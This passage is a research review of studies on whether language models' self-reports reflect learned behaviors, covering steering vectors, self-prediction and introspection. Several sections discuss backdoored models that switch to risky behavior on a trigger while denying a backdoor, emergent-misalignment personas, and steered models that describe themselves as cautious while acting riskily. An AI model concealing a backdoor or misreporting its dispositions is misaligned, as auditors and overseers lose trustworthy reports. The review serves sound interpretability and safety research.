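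Josh Levy made a similar objection in a comment on the earlier write-up, suggesting that fine-tuning might change the model's tendency and, to a lesser extent, its awareness of that tendency. One vector would then carry both changes. Levy pointed out that the vector moved self-report answers less than it moved choices. Levy also thought the questions without "you" were a weak control, because asking "which is better, safety or risk?" hardly differs from asking which one the model prefers. The researchers agreed that their evidence was not conclusive, but they warned against comparing the sizes of the effects because the four sets contain quite different questions.

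Levy's proposal matches the parallel case in the two-axis example. The gradient argument rules out two components with no connection between them, but it allows for partly aligned directions or an earlier feature that feeds both components.

### A behavior the model learned but could not report

Wang and colleagues' backdoored models switched almost perfectly between risky and safe behavior, but were worse than the untuned model at answering whether they had a backdoor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) builds on these findings and describes an adapter for eliciting reports. It treats the models' poor answers about backdoors as a limit of the effect, which weakens when a behavior depends on a trigger.

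A single steering vector was enough to produce the switching. That is strange, because the researchers add the same vector to the last token whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Their tentative explanation involves attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. The last token has a query q, and each earlier token j has a key k_j and a value. The product q·k_j determines how much of that value the last token takes in. Adding a vector x to the last token's state changes its query by Qx, where Q is the matrix that computes queries, so each product becomes

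q·k_j + (Qx)·k_j

If Qx, the change to the query, lines up with the keys of the trigger's tokens, the last token will attend to the trigger whenever it is present. If the values of those tokens also happen to point toward risk, the model will take the gamble. Without the trigger, the same change has no trigger keys to match. To test this, the researchers put the untuned model's queries back into the steered model. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working.

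Steering vectors don't usually work by changing which tokens a model attends to, at least for refusal. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores in their steered models so that steering couldn't change them, performance dropped by only 8.83%.

If the explanation is right, the shared account is consistent with the model's failure to report its backdoor. The model enters a risky state only when it finds the trigger, and a question about backdoors doesn't contain the trigger, so the model isn't in that state when it answers. Training also didn't require the model to represent the fact that it has a backdoor. But the failure isn't evidence for a shared representation, because under the other two accounts a model can just as easily learn a behavior without being able to report it.

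A commenter on *Interim Research Report* offered a different explanation. The model in that experiment had learned to make safe choices whenever the trigger was absent. Admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, so training may have taught the model to deny having one. The researchers replied that they had also trained a version that behaved normally without the trigger. That version reported a backdoor no more often than the untuned model, but it had also learned the behavior much less well. The commenter suggested including the trigger in the question, which would be a useful test of the shared account because the risky state would then be present while the model answered.

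### Self-ratings that follow misalignment and repair

In experiments that Vaugrante and colleagues reported in February 2026, the self-ratings of GPT-4.1 models rose and fell with their behavior. Models trained on wrong trivia answers became more harmful than models trained on insecure code (0.71 against 0.39 on average) and also rated themselves more harmful (0.62 against 0.36). The researchers did not look inside the models.

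The self-reports changed along with the behavior, so they can't be a stock answer left over from the model's original training. The fall in the self-reports also shows that the first round of fine-tuning did not give the model a permanent description of itself.

The correlation of 0.79 is weaker evidence of a common cause than it appears. Of the 15 models, three are untuned, six are misaligned and six are repaired. If both measures ranked the untuned models lowest, the repaired ones next and the misaligned ones highest, but the rankings were unrelated within each group, the expected rank correlation would still be about 0.87. The observed value could therefore arise simply because each round of training moved both measures.

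In the trivia models, the repair also reduced self-rated harmfulness (from 0.62 to 0.14) more than measured harmfulness (from 0.71 to 0.43). The difference may mean that the reports no longer track the behavior as closely, or it could come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has about a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten tries, so it could get a high harmfulness score even if its report of being mostly harmless is accurate.

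Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that training on misaligned data may simply teach a model to describe itself as misaligned. Kocielnik and colleagues call agreement between outputs "weak evidence of a shared disposition".

In a follow-up, the agreement between self-reports and behavior depended on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system in at least 96% of runs. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned system every time. Yet with ten tries per prompt, these models gave at least one harmful answer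 to between 65% and 97% of the prompts. Their numerical self-ratings did rise, from 0.04 in the untuned model to between 0.28 and 0.41, so their self-reports depended partly on how the researchers asked.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that when a model's reports match its behavior, the model may simply be answering in a malicious character, with no access to its internal states. The character would then cause both outputs, even if the model infers the report from the character. Their preliminary analysis of activations fits a single representation less well. In every model, including those whose reports matched their behavior, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment.

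## The case for separate representations

On the parallel account, a model's behavior and its self-report agree after fine-tuning only because the same training changed both. Without such training, nothing would make them agree, so the model's self-descriptions should often be wrong. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving questionnaires to many models and comparing the answers with the models' behavior.

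### Questionnaires that barely predict conduct

Human personality tests may describe chatbots badly, so a mismatch between a model's self-report and its behavior could result from the test itself. To rule that out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that vary among chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model. The answers were stable across runs and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these 2,500 answers on the five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

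Human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51 on average across the traits, so observers could see real differences between the models. The models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because it would still have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although models that called themselves verbose didn't reliably write more words. It was lowest for guardedness, at −0.14, even though human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is uncertain, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the average is 0.18.

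In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behavior more closely. They reworded statements from psychological questionnaires as tendencies in giving advice, such as recommending that people try to see an argument from the other side. They used each statement to generate dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. The researchers asked 25 models how much they agreed with the statements, then had them advise on the dilemmas.

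They compared the models' self-ratings with their advice only on dilemmas that divided human annotators, since a strong social norm could override a model's usual tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. That comparison treats the midpoint of a rating scale as equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, which is debatable. It matters more that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice.

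Both results fit the parallel account but don't establish it. Contreras suggests that developers train models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behavior match. A single representation of caution could then affect both a model's behavior and its self-reports, while a trained way of describing itself hides the effect on the reports.

Another of Contreras's results is hard to explain under the parallel account itself. Some items described a tendency directly, while others described a situation and offered four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If each model had stored a description of its own habits, we would expect both kinds of item to elicit it. The inference account explains the mismatch more easily, because a model that works out its answer from the wording of an item could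 reach a different answer when the wording changes.

### One conversation or two

Even in people, answers to broad personality questions predict specific choices poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions to do a particular thing predict behavior much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward specific tasks. The tasks were a card gambling game, a test of whether the model gives in to other people's opinions, a test of honesty about its own confidence, and an association test for implicit bias.

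They ran each model under 54 conditions, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and measured the correlation between reports and behavior within each model. In half of the experiment, the questionnaire came before the task in the same conversation, and in the other half the two were in separate conversations. The last two columns of the table show how well the reports and the behavior each matched across the two arrangements.

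| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of reports | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Giving in to others | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For giving in to others, the self-reports and the behavior no longer agreed when they were measured in separate conversations. The reports stayed fairly similar, but the behavior changed completely, and in three of the models it nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.89 or lower between the shared and separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the models, so that after rating a policy such as deferring to others, a model tends to follow it for the rest of the conversation. The report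 then influences the behavior through the text of the conversation, and the two can agree without any link between them in the weights. Only the figures for separate conversations bear on how a fine-tuned model describes itself in a fresh conversation.

On honesty, most of the agreement between self-reports and behavior remained, which makes a common cause in the model more plausible. But on implicit bias, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, even across separate conversations. The researchers think both must come from the same training. If so, a self-report can misdescribe a behavior that has the same origin.

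Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14. The broad personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing in either arrangement, with correlations of 0.07 at most.

The researchers then gave each model a character to play, using 30 different descriptions. The models' reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. Their behavior didn't change correspondingly, and none of the nine models that had failed to keep a positive correlation gained one. Character descriptions evidently change what a model says about itself more readily than what it does.

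These correlations may understate how closely self-reports track behavior after fine-tuning. Each model had the same weights in all 54 conditions, so its disposition can't have varied much, and little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. Fine-tuning on lotteries turns a model that sometimes gambles into one that nearly always does, and a change that large should be easier to detect in its self-reports.

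### Nine ways to steer risk-taking

These studies all compare outputs, so none can show where in the model the disagreement arises. In October 2026 several of the same researchers published the steering experiments that now provide the main evidence for the parallel account. Kocielnik and colleagues added the same vector, at the same strength, while a model made risky choices and while it answered questionnaires. They used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

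The models played two games from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many of them are loss cards, what each good card earns and what a loss card costs. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a pot, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the pot is lost. In both games the model chose a number k in advance, either of cards to turn over or of pumps. The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each possible number and computed

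score = log P(k > k_max/2) − log P(k ≤ k_max/2)

where k_max is the largest number allowed. A higher score means more risk.

The researchers scored the questionnaires similarly. On one, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as "Betting a day's income at the horse races". The other is a standard personality test of 44 items that never mention risk. The researchers combined its five scales to match the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to score high on openness and extraversion and low on neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

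The researchers built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families by source. Three families start from pairs of opposed texts, and the basic method is to subtract the model's average internal state for the cautious text from its average state for the risky one. For the fourth family, which uses no descriptions, the model plays many rounds of a game with different stakes. The researchers then subtract its average state in rounds where it leaned toward small numbers from its average state in rounds where it leaned toward large ones.

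The researchers tested each vector against eight random vectors for the same model. They added the vector, then subtracted it, and took the difference between the two scores. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that the random vectors produced, and counted an effect only if the result exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction. The table gives the median for each family.

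| Source of the vector | Ways of building it | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 2 | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality test) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profile typical of risk-takers | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Only the instructions changed both the self-reports and the choices. The two families of vectors built from descriptions of people changed the self-reports but not the choices, passing the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires and in none of 40 tests on the games. The vectors built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 tests on the games, but their typical effect on the questionnaires was no larger than that of a random vector.

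In the two-axis example, an experimenter could show that the representations are separate only by finding one direction that changes choices alone and another that changes reports alone. Kocielnik and colleagues found both. If they had found only directions that change reports, the reason might have been that games are harder to influence than questionnaires. The vectors built from choices rule that out because they changed choices in the games without changing the questionnaire answers.

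The pattern held when the researchers repeated the steering at strengths from half to eight times the original. The choice vectors' effect on choices peaked at 108 units, while their average effect on self-reports never exceeded 3.4. The average effect of the descriptions of people on choices never exceeded 1.3, and in some cases they backfired, making Qwen more cautious in the card game.

The researchers also tried putting the same texts in the system prompt instead of steering with them. This typically had about 11 times the effect of steering, but the descriptions of people still mostly changed the reports. Choices accounted for a median of 15% of the descriptions' combined effect on reports and choices, compared with 51% for the instructions. Weak steering alone therefore doesn't explain why the descriptions had little effect on choices.

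Part of the effect on self-reports may come from wording shared by the personality profile and the personality test. The profile uses phrases such as "outgoing, energetic, sociable", and some of them overlap heavily with test items. But the same vectors changed answers about risky activities, which do not appear in the profile.

### The vectors that seemed to move both

The instruction vectors change choices and reports together, so they look like the shared representation that Wang and colleagues proposed. But an instruction such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" combines risk with a large number. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more vectors from surface features of the games and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. It raised the score in the card game more than the vector from the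 risk instruction did (2.9 against 1.9), although neither sentence mentions risk.

After they subtracted all 12 of these directions from the instruction vectors, only 32% of the effect on choices remained (95% interval 18% to 47%). Another way of averaging the same kind of data gives 14%. The remainder did not pass the threshold at any strength. By contrast, the instruction vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-reports, and the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on choices. The researchers conclude that no family moved both choices and self-reports through a shared disposition.

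That conclusion may be too strong, because players take more risk in this game by turning over more cards. A direction for "many cards" could be part of how a taste for risk affects the choice, and subtracting it would then remove some of the behavior along with the wording. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may express part of the intended policy. The balloon game has the same problem, since more pumps always mean more risk. The lottery questions Wang and colleagues used avoid it, because the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. A version of the card game in which smaller numbers were sometimes riskier would show how much of the lost 68% was due to wording.

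### Removing a direction and removing a route

Vectors that moved the same output tended to point in similar directions, and vectors that moved different outputs were close to right angles. The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher for pairs that moved the same output. To find out whether the small remaining overlap mattered, the researchers used direction removal, which edits the steering vector before it enters the model. If q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular directions of length one that span the vectors to be removed, the edited vector is

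v′ = v − Σᵢ (v·qᵢ)qᵢ

Removing the directions that change self-reports left the instruction vectors with 97% of their effect on choices and the choice vectors with 92%. Removing the directions that change choices left the instruction vectors with 102% of their effect on self-reports, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overlap between the two sets of directions therefore contributes very little to these effects.

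Direction removal tests only what the vector contains when it enters the model. Later layers could still turn two unrelated vectors into the same internal state. Route removal tests for this by ablating the same directions from the model's own activations, at every layer and every token. Each layer has its own version of each direction, because a steering direction changes as it passes through the model. Within eight layers, most of the directions had almost nothing in common with their earlier versions.

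Suppose one vector adds 1 to a first number in layer 10 and another vector adds 1 to a second number in the same layer. Layer 11 adds the two numbers and stores the sum, which the output depends on. The vectors are at right angles in layer 10, so direction removal leaves both unchanged and each keeps its full effect. But both vectors act through the sum, so route removal in layer 11 stops both from working by deleting it.

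When the experiment compared families of vectors that move the same output, route removal caused larger losses than direction removal. After direction removal, the instruction and choice vectors each kept about 92% of their effect on choices without the other's component. After route removal, they kept 61% and 40%, respectively. For self-reports, the vectors from descriptions of risk-takers kept 72% of their effect after direction removal and 38% after route removal, and those from personality profiles kept 76% and 32%. Vectors that are separate where they enter the model can thus depend on the same processing later.

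These figures show that direction removal could miss it if choices and reports also came together in later layers. They don't show that this happens, because they compare vectors with the same target. The right angles are weak evidence for separate representations, since perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. The instruction vectors and the choice vectors are also nearly perpendicular, yet both make the model gamble more. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier search that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code. The stronger evidence is that the choice vectors barely change the reports and the descriptions barely change the choices.

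Route removal can also damage the model's ability to give ratings, and this may have happened when the researchers removed the 12 surface features. Removing them eliminated steering's effect on self-reports, while removing 12 random directions left nearly all of it in place. But removing the surface features also changed the answers of unsteered models, so the lost effect provides little evidence about risk.

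### Moving choices and reports apart

If choices and self-reports depend on different directions, an experimenter should be able to set them independently. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that moves choices with one that moves self-reports. When both vectors pointed toward risk or both toward caution, choices and self-reports moved together 91% of the time. When one vector pointed toward risk and the other toward caution, choices and self-reports moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Every model sometimes took more risk while describing itself as more cautious, and did the reverse about as often.

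These rates count the direction of each shift and ignore its size. They also varied in a way that suggests some connection between choices and self-reports. Some choice vectors moved self-reports slightly in the same direction as choices, and these made it harder to push the two in opposite directions. Each additional unit of this spillover lowered the rate of opposite movement by about 3.8 percentage points. In Qwen, pushing the two in opposite directions succeeded as often as pushing them in the same direction, while in Ministral it succeeded 29 percentage points less often.

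A model can report more caution while acting with less, which is a clear practical danger for auditors. The result is less decisive about mechanism, because the report and the behavior could still normally depend on a shared representation. Steering might change the two outputs after that representation has already influenced both.

### Would fine-tuning change the result?

The most serious objection is that nobody had fine-tuned these four models to take risks. The experiment shows that ordinary models have directions that affect only choices and others that affect only reports, but not which of them fine-tuning would change. Training on lotteries could change both, as the parallel account holds, or strengthen a third direction that none of the nine methods found. Wang and colleagues trained vectors only on choices, and those vectors also changed the model's reports, so directions with both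 effects seem to exist in at least one model.

The difference may lie in the range of situations each vector had to cover. Wang and colleagues trained each vector to produce the risky answer across many unrelated situations, from money to likes on a meme. The choice vectors in the steering study each came from a single game, and they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, with an interval from 3% to 13%. One vector built from the balloon game raised the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by only 0.03.

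This is a problem for the parallel account because both games are behavior. Seven percent of the median effect of 42.1 is about 3 units, which is below the threshold and not far from the 1.8 units by which the same family moved self-reports. The effect therefore transfers from one gambling game to another about as weakly as it does from gambling to self-reports. The vectors may have failed to change the reports because they carry something specific to one game, which is irrelevant to a questionnaire about horse races and personality.

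The way the researchers built these vectors makes that more likely. They compared rounds in which the model leaned toward turning over many cards with rounds in which it leaned toward few, but the stakes also differed between rounds. A model presumably turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains, so the vector could represent that the round is favorable and contain no taste for risk. A player who believes the odds are good will bet more without becoming a risk-taker, and would have no reason to describe themselves as one. To isolate the taste for risk, an experimenter would have to keep the stakes fixed and compare a model that gambles with one that doesn't, which fine-tuning makes possible.

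Human risk-taking is also inconsistent across tasks. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's answers agreed across questionnaires, but their behavior in one risk task correlated only weakly with their behavior in others and with their answers. If a model has no general tendency to take risks before fine-tuning, its self-report can't be grounded in one. Fine-tuning on a wide range of gambles might create that tendency.

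Model size probably doesn't explain why these four models' results differ from Gemma-2-9B's. Gemma-2-9B has only about a billion more parameters, yet it described its risk preference correctly every time after Bozoukov and colleagues had fine-tuned it on lotteries. Larger models might still connect the two outputs better, and accurate self-reports may depend on size in some tasks.

Two of the measurements also have weaknesses. The models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number, so those scores use about 4% of the probability the models assigned to possible replies. Dividing by the effect of random vectors made the models harder to compare on the risk questionnaire, though easier to compare on the other three measures, so the figure of 33.4 for the instruction vectors is the least reliable in the table. Neither problem affects the main pattern, which also appears in the card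 game and the personality test.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a weak link. Researchers could test this with the same method by fine-tuning the same four models on varied lotteries and rebuilding the vectors. If training strengthens the link, vectors built from a fine-tuned model's choices should begin to move its questionnaire answers and should carry over from one game to the other. If the outputs stay separate, the model would describe itself as a risk-taker after training, but researchers could still remove its gambling without changing that description. The closest existing result is the near-right angle that Weckauff and colleagues measured in their fine-tuned models, but an angle alone can't settle the question.

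## Self-prediction, and the case that reports are inferred

Researchers can test the inference account by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider that has the same evidence, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. Binder and colleagues made this comparison in October 2024, three months before the founding paper on behavioral self-awareness, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. These models are now old, but researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

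### Two models predict one

Binder and colleagues call the model whose behavior is being predicted M1. In one example, M1 has to continue a story about a woman who talks with the ghost of an old beggar, and its continuation begins "The ghost would regale her". In a separate conversation, M1 is shown the same request and asked what the second character of its response would be. The correct answer is "h", and M1 has to give it immediately, without writing out the story or any reasoning.

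The questions ask about a property of the response because a model could answer a question about the whole response by continuing the story and ignoring the text around it. Other questions ask for the first word, or whether a number would be even. Some resemble the lottery task. One asks whether M1 would pick the more wealth-seeking option when choosing between raising a company's prices and sparing its customers.

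The researchers recorded M1's most likely answers to thousands of prompts, then fine-tuned it on about 30,000 questions about those answers. They fine-tuned M2, a different model, on the same number and mix of questions about M1. The test used new kinds of prompts. For example, after training on the second character of Wikipedia sentences, both models had to give the second character of the next animal in M1's list.

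Before training, the models' predictions of their own behavior were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's self-prediction accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama reached 48.5% on its own behavior, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's answers, scored only 31.8% on the same questions. The gap also appeared in reverse, with Llama scoring 36.6% on GPT-4o's behavior, so GPT-4o wasn't simply worse at the task. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

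GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, so more data did not close the gap. But the wording may have handicapped M2, because its training questions also said "you" even though the answers came from M1. If a model finds the second character by first working out its own response, M2 would start from the wrong response and have to learn to disregard it. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to be enough for M2 to learn this.

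M1's predictions also reflected how likely each answer was. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On lists of animals, Llama's average calibration error was 23.0 points before training, 8.7 after training on its own behavior, and 21.3 after training on another model's. Llama's predictions were also well calibrated for the second and third most likely answers, even though its training data contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. Llama's advantage was clear for first words and second characters, but not for picking among options or for ethical choices, which are the questions closest to the lotteries.

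### When the behavior changes

Binder and colleagues then changed the behavior of M1, the GPT-4o trained on self-prediction, to see whether its predictions would change too. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of which asked what the model would do. This also changed the model's answers to prompts it had not seen. When continuing the list France, Japan, Portugal, the original M1 answered Somalia and the changed model answered China, so the correct prediction for the second character of the answer changed from "o" to "h".

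On new prompts where the changed model behaved differently from the original, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. To check whether the new behavior was just easier to guess, the researchers also balanced the test so that both behaviors were equally predictable, and the difference remained.

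This result is hard to explain if M1 had memorized a description of its habits, because the description would now be out of date. General knowledge about language models doesn't explain it either, since training on 1,000 answers about countries and similar topics would hardly change that knowledge. On the parallel account, the training would have had to update a separate set of predictions, including predictions about prompts outside the training data.

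In self-simulation, one form of the shared account, the model works out its response internally and then describes it. This requires no such update, because the changed weights that produce "China" when the model continues the list would also produce it as a step toward answering "h". The calibration result also fits self-simulation, because a simulated response could carry information about how likely the alternatives were.

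The evidence for self-simulation is indirect, and the changed model's self-predictions were wrong nearly two thirds of the time. When the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change the behavior, models tended to lose the ability to predict themselves. The model in this experiment had also already practiced self-prediction on 30,000 questions, whereas the models in the lottery experiments describe themselves without practice. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to predict itself can update its predictions after learning a new behavior, but it doesn't show how an untrained model can describe what it has learned.

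### Where the advantage disappears

Most models did no better than the guessing baseline at predicting properties of their longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character or the number of words in an explanation, which is expected if they predict by self-simulation. GPT-4o also failed to predict the third word of its own response.

Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" The failure here is more relevant to learned dispositions, because giving in to this pressure is a general tendency, much closer to a taste for risk than the second character of a response is. Llama predicted its own reaction 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction 76.5% of the time. Llama thus had no advantage over an outsider, as expected if self-reports are inferred. Self-simulation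 might still work for shorter responses, since a model may need several words to back down.

Self-prediction training did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. After the training, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on a task about predicting its own next words, which closely resembles the training. Its overall score was 0.48, slightly below the score of a control model that was given examples of similar tasks in its prompt.

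Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to predict its behavior in a concrete scenario but not state its general goals. Yet the question "Risk or safety?" is about a general preference, and fine-tuned models answer it well.

### A model is most similar to itself

M2's failures could also have a simpler cause. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. Perhaps any model predicts the behavior of similar models better than that of dissimilar ones, and no model is more similar to it than itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (March 2025) and built an experiment that takes similarity into account.

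They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and did no fine-tuning. Their main subject was grammar, because there are two ways to measure what a model knows about it. Take two sentences that differ in one detail, where S₁ is grammatical and S₂ is not. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

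To measure a model's stated preference, the researchers asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. Some of the models were versions of OLMo, an open model family, that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The analysis covered 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

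In simplified form, the researchers fitted

match(A, B) = a + b·similarity(A, B) + c·[A = B]

where match(A, B) is the correlation between model A's statements and model B's probabilities, and the last bracket is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access to their own knowledge, c should be positive. Similarity did raise the match (b was 0.10), but being the same model added nothing. In fact, a model's match with itself was slightly lower than its similarity to itself would predict. The result was the same in a second experiment on predicting the next word, even when the text was nonsense or a random sequence of words and there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

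The missing same-model effect is good evidence against privileged access, but weak evidence against grounding. Suppose that A's stated preference is just its own direct preference plus unrelated noise, so the report depends on A's own state and on nothing else. If the two correlate at r, and A's direct preferences correlate with B's at s, then A's statements correlate with B's direct preferences at

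r·s

For A itself, s is 1 and the correlation is r, which falls exactly on the trend for the other models. So c would be zero even though every report was grounded. In the extreme case of two identical copies of a model, each copy's reports would describe both copies equally accurately, although each report depends only on the copy that produced it.

The weak correlations are stronger evidence against grounding. Within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, so a model's own probabilities accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in its statements. On average, the correlation was only 0.03 lower when the statements were compared with the probabilities of unrelated models. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the question. The focus on disputed sentences probably lowered the correlations,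 but they still suggest that models judge grammar largely through a different process from the one they use to write.

Song and colleagues think Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. Using a near-copy of M1 as M2 would control for similarity, but the near-copy's success wouldn't count against self-simulation, because it could predict M1 by simulating its own response, which would usually be the same as M1's.

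The behavior-change experiment partly answers the objection. The changed model differed from the original by only 1,000 training examples, but its predictions matched its own behavior better than they matched the original's, on prompts chosen because the two models behaved differently. Song and colleagues did not find this kind of same-model effect in models without self-prediction training.

Song and colleagues also offer an explanation for the experiments on insecure code. A model's original training data may already associate unsafe code with descriptions of people or systems that write it, so fine-tuning on the code could also make the model more likely to produce those descriptions. This is a reasonable explanation for the report "The code I write is insecure", but it works less well for the word game.

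### What an outsider could know

In the sampling-temperature study of August 2025, Song and colleagues compared models' reports about themselves with predictions by other models. They had already found that the models judged their own temperature by the kind of sentence they wrote. For the comparison, they kept only sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) or high ones (1.5 or above). The model that wrote each sentence had already judged the temperature in the same reply. Each of the four models then judged the temperature from the sentence and the request that prompted it. No model did better than chance, and the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the others.

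This was an unusually hard test for a model to pass. The network gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T affects only the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling temperature affects the network's internal state only through the words the model has already written, which an outsider can also read. A fine-tuned preference for risk, however, is in the weights and can affect every step of the computation. A model's failure to report its temperature therefore provides little evidence about whether models can report learned behaviors.

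The study was mainly a reply to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had proposed calling any accurate self-report introspective if the state it describes helped cause it. Song and colleagues want a stricter definition, under which introspection has to be more reliable than any method that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

By that standard, the lottery reports may not count as introspection, because an outsider can easily find out whether a model is risk-seeking by offering it a few gambles. Binder and colleagues' definition leads to a similar result, since it excludes any fact that a stronger model could report after seeing the first model's training data. One of their examples is a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplication after training on many corrections of its mistakes. Likewise, anyone who reads a few dozen of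 the lottery examples will notice that the model always gambles.

Lindsey uses a different comparison to claim that the lottery result requires privileged access. The fine-tuned model answers with none of the examples in its prompt, so its report must come from its weights, and another model given the same prompt would lack that information. Neither comparison shows whether the report is grounded, because a cached self-description would also be in the weights. A better test would use a model that was trained on the lottery examples but didn't learn to gamble. If it still described itself as a risk-taker, its report would reflect the training data rather than its behavior.

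### Learned abstractions without monitoring

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey takes a position between these two sides. He accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. He would call what Binder and colleagues found self-modeling or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

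This reading fits the evidence well. A model that works out its answer in order to find the second character uses its own abstractions, as it does when it continues a story. It doesn't need to represent the answer as its own. This reading also easily explains the similarity effect, because related models have learned similar abstractions.

Lindsey mentions one case in which the mechanism for self-knowledge is separate from the ability it concerns. Earlier research on a Claude model found that one mechanism registers whether a person or place is familiar to the model, while others retrieve the facts about that person or place. The model can therefore report whether it knows something without retrieving those facts. This supports the parallel account, at least for this kind of report.

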